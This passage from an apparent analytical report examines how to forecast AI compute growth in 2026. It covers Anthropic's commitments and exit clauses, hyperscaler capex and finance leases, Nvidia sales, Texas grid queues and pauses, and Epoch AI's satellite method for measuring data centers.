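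Anthropic signed for its next round before the previous one had finished. Its minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion in mid-2026. It has since added roughly $245 billion, a figure that, unlike the earlier ones, includes leases. It signed most of this after its revenue had taken off, so it had already learned something about returns from models on sale while larger clusters were still under construction. This suggests that Epoch AI's feedback loop is less strict than the argument assumes, at least while revenue grows this fast. A developer with flat sales would find it harder to sign so far ahead.

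Companies that buy compute a year or more ahead sometimes misjudge how much they will need. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic rents more at short notice, at a higher price per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that this short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in a single quarter, nearly as much as the company's entire compute bill in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the rented capacity consists of Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

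Renting takes almost no time because the chips are already running. It adds nothing to the world's supply, since Anthropic gains the computing capacity SpaceX gives up. A forecaster who adds up construction spending will miss such rentals, even though they can change the size of a developer's next training run within a quarter.

Longer-term capacity arrives slowly. Cape Fear Advisors describes $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as conditional on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or open to termination. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. So 98% of this compute, if it comes at all, will come more than ten months from now, and counting the whole sum toward next year's models would place most of it far too early.

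Anthropic's own capex includes almost none of the spending on its compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet started. The leases are the earlier signal because a lease starts only when the owner hands over the equipment or building. Anthropic's capex may include more of the spending as the company begins to buy chips directly and install them in rented data centers, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. It will then have to order and install more of its compute before that compute is ready.

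### What each kind of spending points to

Lags differ so much by asset that a single capex figure mixes signals about different years. The table below counts from autumn 2026, using the durations above and adding four to twelve months for training and release.

| Spending that starts in autumn 2026 | Compute ready | First large model released |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to a finished building | within weeks or months | early 2027 to early 2028 |
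| Chips ordered now | spring to autumn 2027 | late 2027 to late 2028 |
| A new data center | late 2027 to late 2028 | 2028 to late 2029 |
| A new power plant | late 2028 to late 2029 | 2029 to late 2030 |
| A new advanced chip factory | from late 2030 | 2031 or later |

The dates are only as accurate as the durations used to calculate them, and they assume that the developer uses the new capacity for training as soon as it can. The dates for a campus with several buildings would also spread over a range of years, as they did for Abilene.

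Microsoft reported $45.2 billion of capex, including finance leases, for the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier. About 75% of that went to short-lived assets, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The share was about 66% in the previous three quarters and 50% a year earlier.

Those percentages are more useful to a forecaster than the total. Spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third, from $17 billion to $11 billion. If these figures are taken at face value, Microsoft is adding far more compute for 2027 than it did for 2026, and less new space for the years after that.

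Some of the shift comes from the higher memory prices, CPU purchases and smaller leases described earlier. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds such as Nebius, which pays for the equipment. Their contract, signed in late 2025, is worth nearly $20 billion and runs into the 2030s. udn interprets the shift as a preference for equipment that quickly brings in revenue. Chips that Microsoft buys for that reason may go to customers who never train a frontier model.

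Buildings matter most for compute several years out. If Microsoft's long-lived spending stays at this level through 2027, it will have fewer new sites of its own to fill in 2028 and 2029, and would have to rent more from companies whose construction spending isn't in Microsoft's accounts. If the long-lived share rises again, compute growth may look slow for a year or so while new buildings go up.

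## Which figures in company accounts are firm commitments?

Lead times matter only if a company carries out its plans. The table ranks the main kinds of published figures by how much it would cost the company to abandon the spending they describe.

| Figure | If the company changes its mind | Example from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex already reported | Too late, the money is spent | About $210 billion in one quarter at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
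| Purchase commitments | It usually has to pay anyway | Anthropic's minimum of $111.1 billion to Google |
| Leases signed but not begun | It owes rent once the owner delivers | Part of a $152 billion total at Alphabet |
| Guidance for the current year | It publishes a new forecast | $720–740 billion for the same four companies |
| Options and contracts with short notice | It gives notice or lets the option lapse | Anthropic's SpaceX contracts, up to $120.5 billion |
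| Letters of intent and announced plans | It owes little or nothing | OpenAI's 10 GW plan with Nvidia, announced in 2025 |

The order reflects legal obligation, not how likely the company is to spend the money. Guidance is not legally binding, but by the end of September 2026 the four companies had already spent about 70% of the amount they forecast for the year. A payment due in 2040 is legally binding, but nobody knows whether the company will still be able to make it. Guidance is usually the better predictor for the next few quarters, while contracts are more useful for later years.

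### The September quarter and the 2026 forecasts

Fitzgerald collected the four companies' figures for July to September 2026, along with their forecasts for the calendar year.

| Company | Capex in the quarter | Change on a year earlier | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
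| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $140 billion or more (his estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The total depends on whether it includes finance leases. When a finance lease starts, the company records the equipment's full value, although it will pay over several years. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes these leases, but its $220 billion forecast covers only cash capex.

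Fitzgerald's figures for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, suggest how much finance leases can change a capex total. He puts AWS's $51.1 billion at a little over 73% of Amazon's capex, which implies a company total of about $70 billion. Against $78.7 billion, the share would be 65%. The difference of about $9 billion is probably finance leases, and excluding them would lower the total for the four companies from $210 billion to about $201 billion. A published total several billion dollars below $210 billion therefore probably excludes some of these leases.

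Mixing the two definitions also distorts estimates of remaining spending. Fitzgerald's total for the first nine months is just over $515 billion, and subtracting the other three companies' spending leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. Subtracting that from Amazon's forecast leaves only $41 billion for the last quarter, about half of what it reported for the third. Part of this apparent drop arises because the $179 billion includes leases and the forecast does not.

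Microsoft counts finance leases in its capex, so a landlord's delay can lower the figure. It had expected about $50 billion for the quarter, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), but the late deliveries described earlier left it almost $5 billion short. Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $52 billion to reach its new forecast. This is consistent with its finance chief's expectation of more than $50 billion for the quarter.

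Meta's capex figure excludes most of the cost of its two large joint ventures, in Louisiana and Texas. Meta will invest 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, or about $8 billion, and others will spend the remaining $33 billion. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's $8 billion would appear in its capex. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

### Purchase commitments and leases that have not begun

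A purchase commitment is a signed promise to buy goods or services in the future. The firmest kind is take-or-pay, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

Alphabet's finance chief told investors that the company had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Together they come to more than $1 trillion, over five times Alphabet's planned capex for this year.

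Alphabet's $924 billion total is good evidence that the company expects to keep building for a long time, but a poor basis for estimating its compute in any particular year. The payments run over several years, and the figure comes without a schedule. The total also covers energy and inventory, so dividing it by Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, which would give 24 GW, isn't a reliable way to estimate capacity. Some of what Alphabet has agreed to buy may also end up in other companies' data centers, because Google now sells them systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs.

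A lease that has not begun is a little less firm than a take-or-pay contract, because the tenant's payments depend on the landlord delivering. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one such lease, in which the data-center company TeraWulf will provide about 401 MW in Kentucky for 20 years. TeraWulf plans to deliver the capacity in stages during 2027 and 2028. If construction runs late, both the rent and the compute start later.

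### How firm is Anthropic's $900.9 billion?

Anthropic's obligations are more useful to a forecaster than Alphabet's because Anthropic has published a rough timetable for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the figures from the amended prospectus of November 10.

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
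| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. Only 8% of the total falls in the first year, but that is still a large increase, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The fall after 2030 reflects the end dates of the contracts Anthropic has signed so far, so it is weak evidence of how much compute the company will want by then.

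The best evidence on how much of this Anthropic could escape concerns an earlier and smaller total. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners and described about 80% of it as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carried the Reuters report, gives enough detail to reconstruct that share:

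- Google, at least $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote.
- Amazon, $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, on similar terms.
- Microsoft, $31.4 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, which Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.
- Broadcom, which supplies chips and networking equipment, about $161.2 billion of leases that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

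These four total $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI and more than $20 billion for capacity from the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic called the $518 billion a minimum, but it included the maximum Anthropic might pay xAI.

The same percentage may not apply to the $900.9 billion, which includes contracts Anthropic signed later. Cape Fear Advisors' separate count of $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements offers a rough check. If all of that is part of the $900.9 billion, about three-quarters of the total is firm, close to the earlier share.

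Journalists have also published totals between these two. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 to $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which combines commitments with spending that may never happen. Plotted by date, these figures would show Anthropic's obligations rising by 74% in six weeks. Some of that increase was new business, but much of it probably came from counting different things.

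Anthropic's income is much less firm than its obligations. Its customers can mostly cut their usage at short notice, and Kahn reports that in June 2026 they had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. The first year looks safe, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That is about twice what falls due in that year. Later payments depend on revenue that customers have not yet promised.

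### Exit clauses, options and letters of intent

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much looser. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and said either company could leave on 90 days' notice. A week later, Elon Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, with the notice period applying only afterward, and said the short term was SpaceX's idea (The Telegraph India, *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*). A forecaster who counted on three years of compute from the prospectus would have been relying on a deal that Musk described as lasting six months.

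The companies have since enlarged the deal, but Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) confirms that Anthropic kept the exit clause in the November 10 amendment. Neither side can cancel the contracts during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. If either side gave notice on the day each period ended, the contracts would finish around the end of April and the end of June.

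Less than a fifth of the deal's $120.5 billion is therefore firm from December 2026 onward, when Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity. Seven months at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, from December to June, come to about $22 billion, and the first contract could end two months before that.

According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated online in November, the contracts would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither company had announced a cancellation by then. A cancellation could make Anthropic's next training run smaller and SpaceX's larger.

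An option works much like a contract after its minimum term, because the holder can take more capacity later but does not have to. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Anthropic announced it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in a deal it valued only at "tens of billions of dollars". "Up to" usually means the figure is a ceiling. The minimum payments to Google in Anthropic's prospectus are much better evidence of a firm commitment, and they show that a vague announcement can later turn into a firm contract.

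Letters of intent are even less binding, because they record what the parties hope to agree. OpenAI's 2025 plan to use 10 GW of Nvidia systems was based on one. Around the same time, OpenAI announced agreements with AMD for 6 GW and with Oracle for $300 billion over five years. Adding these deals together could also count some capacity twice, since Oracle could install Nvidia's chips in the data centers it builds for OpenAI.

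### One set of chips in several accounts

Firmer figures have the same problem, because a chip can appear in the accounts of the company that made it, the company that bought it and the company that rents it. The Colossus 1 site in Memphis is an example.

1. Nvidia sold the chips, more than 220,000 of them, and counted the money as revenue.
2. xAI bought them and counted the cost as capex, together with the cost of the building and power equipment.
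3. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, and its payments became part of its spending on compute.
4. SpaceX, as xAI's owner, began to report the rent as revenue. In its third-quarter accounts an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of revenue, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* cites a Bloomberg report that this was Anthropic.

The original rent of $1.25 billion a month for three years comes to about $45 billion, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). At Epoch AI's typical prices, the site, which has about 300 MW, would cost about $11 billion to build and equip, including about $8 billion for servers and networking. If we treat that $8 billion as Nvidia's revenue and add xAI's $11 billion and Anthropic's $45 billion, we get $64 billion of apparent AI spending for a site that would cost about $11 billion.

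The example is rough because Colossus was not a typical site, some of the $8 billion went to other suppliers, and the rent also covers electricity, staff, SpaceX's profit and part of Colossus 2.

Specialized financing companies make data-center spending harder to trace. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The purchase will appear as revenue at Broadcom and as a lease at Anthropic, but not in any hyperscaler's capex. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the lease, which adds a contingent figure for the same equipment. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, up to about $43 billion.

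Companies rarely publish enough detail for an analyst to subtract the overlaps between their figures. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's biggest deals appear in Google's and Amazon's accounts only as part of much larger totals. Some of Alphabet's $924 billion will probably pay for capacity that Anthropic has already agreed to rent, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much.

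The safest method is to add up only one kind of figure. Developers' contracts show who will have access to compute, and cloud companies' capex shows how much money is going into sites. The best way to find out how many chips exist is to count the chipmaker's sales.

### Why chip sales come later and say more

Chips arrive near the end of a project, so chip sales give less warning than guidance or construction spending. But they are a much closer measure of actual compute, because they exclude land and buildings, count each chip only once, and include buyers whose spending does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts.

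Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. Tracking only the four largest spenders would miss much of the growth.

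Revenue still has to be converted into compute, and the amount of compute per dollar changes. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems brought in almost $20 billion of the quarter's sales, and newer chips usually do more arithmetic per dollar. But Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and plans to change its prices in its next fiscal year, so its revenue could rise without a matching rise in compute. Nvidia also forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one, but the current quarter has an extra week, so the increase per week is about 4%.

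Epoch AI tries to remove these distortions by estimating how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have each sold and multiplying by the chips' speed. Compute can grow much faster than the number of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but the computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s because the newer chips are faster.

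Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The estimate includes no Vera Rubin sales because Nvidia had not reported any by July.

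The four companies' capex rose 84%, so this growth implies that each dollar bought about 36% more compute than a year earlier, close to the usual 30% improvement in chips. The comparison is loose because it uses one quarter of capex at four companies and a trend in worldwide chip sales.

The chip estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. *AI Chip Sales* also counts chips when they are ready for installation, so some may not be installed for weeks or months. Nvidia says that hyperscalers got the first Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. If others can match that, a chip sale would precede a working cluster by only about a month.

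Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers provide an earlier signal. At the end of October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expects to fulfill $69 billion of this by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and the rest later. Nvidia has to honor these agreements even if its customers cut their orders, so it has good reason not to order far more than it expects to sell. But it attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear agreements for memory, and some of the increase may reflect higher prices.

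## What do power contracts, permits and satellite images add?

Company accounts show how much a company plans to spend, but seldom where it will build or how far along each site is. Power contracts, permits and satellite images can provide much of that information. A data center needs a grid connection or its own power plant, so developers have to file papers with utilities and regulators well before the chips arrive. Satellite images can also show the site once crews start clearing land.

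### What each kind of power deal reveals

| Evidence | What it costs the developer | What a forecaster learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Little, sometimes only a form | Size, region and hoped-for start date | Whether anyone will build |
| Signed agreement with a utility | Deposits, connection costs, often minimum bills | Peak demand at a particular site | Which chips, and who will use them |
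| Power purchase agreement | Payments for a plant's output, usually for years | How much electricity the buyer expects to need | Often, which site the power is for |
| Air permit for turbines or backup generators | A detailed application | Address, owner, generator size | Whether the plan will change |
| Contract to restart a nuclear plant | A long commitment to a plant that cannot yet run | Demand the buyer expects years ahead | How much of that demand is AI |

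A connection request usually gives the most warning. *Large Load Update*, by Mark Henry, chief engineer at the Texas grid's reliability monitor, describes the requests on file in late 2025, when they had just passed 200 GW. Most of those projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, about two and a half years later.

A signed agreement is a stronger signal because it costs money to break. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes a standard contract for large customers that the staff of the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed in November 2026. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection and a nonrefundable contribution to the wider transmission network. Its contracted peak demand would set a minimum bill, so a developer that booked far more power than it needed would pay for the difference.

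Power purchase agreements, in which a company buys a plant's electricity under a long contract, are harder to interpret. The plant may be far from any of the buyer's data centers and feed a shared grid. Even when the plant is next to the data center, the contract may not determine how much power the site can take, as Amazon found in Pennsylvania. A deal to reopen a closed reactor, as at Three Mile Island, has the same weakness but gives longer warning, because repairs and safety reviews come before any power.

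On-site gas turbines need an air-quality permit, as do the diesel generators that nearly every data center keeps for emergencies. Epoch AI finds that permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Developers have often sized backup generators to cover the whole site, which makes generator capacity a rough measure of peak demand. At the largest AI sites, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand, so this method underestimates their demand.

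### Why connection queues overstate demand

An interconnection queue is the list of projects that have asked a grid operator for a connection. The best known is that of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. Requests from large users in its queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). ERCOT (2026) counted about 410 GW in March 2026. By late July the total was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 91 GW.

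Joining ERCOT's large-load queue took only an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. A developer that doesn't know which utility can connect it first therefore has good reason to ask several, and each request adds its full size to the total. Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025) now makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but not in other states such as Ohio or Virginia. Requests from a single utility can also move the total. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW to a slew of requests that Oncor submitted.

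Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Figures for completed projects suggest how much. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to switch on and had seen 3.9 GW operating, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker built from ERCOT's slides. The tracker calculates that the 3.9 GW is 0.9% of a 439 GW queue. That comparison is too harsh because most of the requests were less than a year old. The share is about 6% of the 63 GW on file at the end of 2024, and some of those projects were probably still under construction.

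Chip supply also limits what Texas could connect. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center revenue of $107.6 billion corresponds to equipment for about 4 GW, or 17 GW in a year. Including cooling and losses, the year's figure is roughly 22 GW of site power. Data centers account for about 427 GW of the Texas requests, so supplying them would take Nvidia around 20 years at this rate, even if it sold to nobody else. Doubling the output to allow for other chipmakers still leaves ten years. The calculation is crude, and chip production is growing quickly, but most applicants in late 2025 wanted to start within three years.

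Construction data provide a similar check. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that a little over 23 GW of data-center capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. Two months later, Texas alone had about ten times that much in its queue.

### What happened when Texas asked for deposits

In June 2026 Texas adopted a process in which ERCOT studies large projects in groups. To enter the first group, called Batch Zero, developers had to submit technical studies by July 10. Most also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW project that is $50 million, or less than 0.2% of the site's roughly $30 billion cost.

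In early September ERCOT sorted the projects provisionally.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Requested power | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load: keeps capacity from earlier studies | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% |
| Studied load: second tier of Batch Zero | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% |

The three categories total 496.5 GW across 735 projects. A few weeks earlier, ERCOT had counted 474 GW across more than 1,800 projects. The two counts must differ in some way, so the shares are more useful than the totals.

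ERCOT's sorting shortened the list of serious projects but not the queue itself, because the deposit was only one of the conditions and an excluded project can try again in a later group. Even the top category looks too large to be a forecast for the next few years, since it equals nearly three-quarters of the Texas grid's record demand.

A deposit is stronger evidence that a developer plans to build when the developer would lose more of it by withdrawing. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining deposit. Developers and legislators have objected, and the commission may soften the rule. Developers would then lose less money by leaving the queue, which would shorten it, but they would also risk less by joining with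 a doubtful project.

### The Texas pauses

Texas then made two policy changes in two months that altered what its grid approvals and permits indicate. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. In response, ERCOT halted its Batch Zero study and stopped approving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. BloombergNEF estimated that this could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits that data centers needed.

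The permit pause ended in mid-November. One of the first approvals afterward was an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause was apparently still in force on November 28. ERCOT was due to report on the audit by December 10, and the commission planned to discuss it a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

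While the grid pause lasts, a lack of new approvals doesn't show how many developers want to build. The pause also gives developers a reason to seek power in ways that leave evidence outside the queue. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that campuses with their own gas turbines are exempt, and ERCOT says that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside its process. A forecaster who watched only the queue could mistake a move to on-site power for a fall in demand.

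Air permits are the place to look for such projects, although the permit pause made those harder to interpret too. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) cites a report by two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, which found that within days of Abbott's September order the environmental agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. Both statements can be true because a preliminary approval is not a permit, so a forecaster needs to record the two as different events.

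### The federal orders to six grid operators

Most of the country's other large grids answer to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). On June 18, 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders to the six regional operators it regulates, requiring each to defend its rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. The orders cover new customers of 50 MW or more at a single site (National Law Review, *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). FERC wanted operators to study connection requests faster, make large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need and discourage speculative applications. It thought 60 to 90 days should be enough for a transmission study.

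The operators had until August 17 to respond, could ask for up to 90 more days, and had filed their proposals by mid-November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review. That is far longer than FERC envisioned for the transmission study alone, although PJM's review would cover more. Other operators focused on customers that can cut their use when power is short or that bring their own generation.

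FERC can still impose different changes. If the rules do become stricter, queues in these regions may shrink because fewer developers file duplicate requests, even if their building plans stay the same. Faster studies would also leave less time between a request and a connection. Comparing queue totals from before and after such a change would therefore give a misleading picture of demand.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

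Satellite images do not depend on what a developer chooses to file. Epoch AI combines them with permits and company statements in six steps.

1. **Find the site.** Researchers start from announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and they sometimes find one site while looking for another. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with Amazon's in Indiana.

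2. **Confirm that it is an AI data center.** They look for three things together: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse may have one of these but not all three.

3. **Date the construction.** Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are blurry but frequent enough to show when crews cleared the land and finished the roofs.

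4. **Measure the cooling.** Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling a site needs depends on the power of its computers. On sharper images, researchers identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts the count into cooling capacity. Dividing by an allowance for heat from other equipment gives IT power.

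5. **Check the result against documents.** For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total site power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

6. **Convert power into chips, compute and cost.** If the owner has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI assumes the types that the company was buying about a quarter before the building opened.

Abilene shows how to convert power into chips and cost. Epoch AI assumes that total site power is 1.4 times IT power, or 1.2 times for hyperscalers like Google and Amazon. Dividing each building's 147 MW by 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, close to the 103 MW implied by Epoch AI's current total of 824 MW for eight buildings. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, as in Nvidia's GB200 servers, and other equipment multiplies that by 1.74, a building holds about 49,000 chips. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the eight buildings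 hold roughly 1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.02 million. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $31 billion.

Some of this is still inference. Oracle told investors in September that it had received six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the other two opened around November 1, but Oracle had not confirmed this when Kern wrote later that month.

### Where the estimates go wrong

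The cooling step can introduce large errors. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs it. After Epoch AI adjusted the model using other estimates for the same sites, however, its results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. Misidentifying the type of unit can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

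For one building at Google's Omaha site, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, and the cooling-water flow listed in a permit implies almost the same figure. The permit confirms the cooling estimate but not the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each Omaha building at 79 MW, so a count of cooling towers alone would have suggested a much larger data center.

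Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI cannot use its cooling-based method on them. Permits can go out of date, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. The sources Epoch AI lists for its power estimates also vary by site. They include state environmental filings for some sites, a company blog post for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus and a *Wall Street Journal* article for xAI's Colossus 2.

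Researchers have not found every data center. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and the estimated share was 46%. The 90% confidence interval for that share is 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing 21% to 70% of the total. Sites under about 100 MW are easy to overlook. Coverage of China is also thin, with three of the 86 sites in September, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The database is therefore much better for following the largest American sites than for adding up the world's compute.

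### The record for a single site

Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024 the largest site's IT power has doubled about every ten months, and the largest site's compute about every seven months. The difference comes from newer chips.

| | August 2024 | Early December 2026 | Largest projected for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 237 MW (Google Papillion) | 1,246 MW (Colossus 2) | 2,263 MW (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin) |
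| Compute | 80,000 H100e (Google Papillion) | 1.48 million H100e (Colossus 2) | 3.7 million H100e (Meta Hyperion) |

Epoch AI published the compute trend in June 2026. Extending it to December gives 1.4 to 1.5 million H100e, which matches Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling every nine months over a longer period, so the record has risen faster than that history suggested.

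The projected sites fall short of both trends. Power doubles about every 20 months and compute about every ten between today's largest site and the largest planned for 2028. This may be an early sign of a slowdown, but Epoch AI adds a site only after construction starts, so the projections leave out any site that could break ground in 2027 and be built fast enough to set a record in 2028. Completion dates can also move up, and Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to be finished in 2028, a year or two sooner than it estimated in 2025. The projections are best treated as a minimum for 2028.

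Ranking sites by power can also put them in the wrong order for compute. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less compute (about 820,000 H100e against 1.02 million). Power rankings can change quickly, too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, listed New Carlisle as the largest site and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Within weeks, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW and put it first.

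### Who will use the site, and for what?

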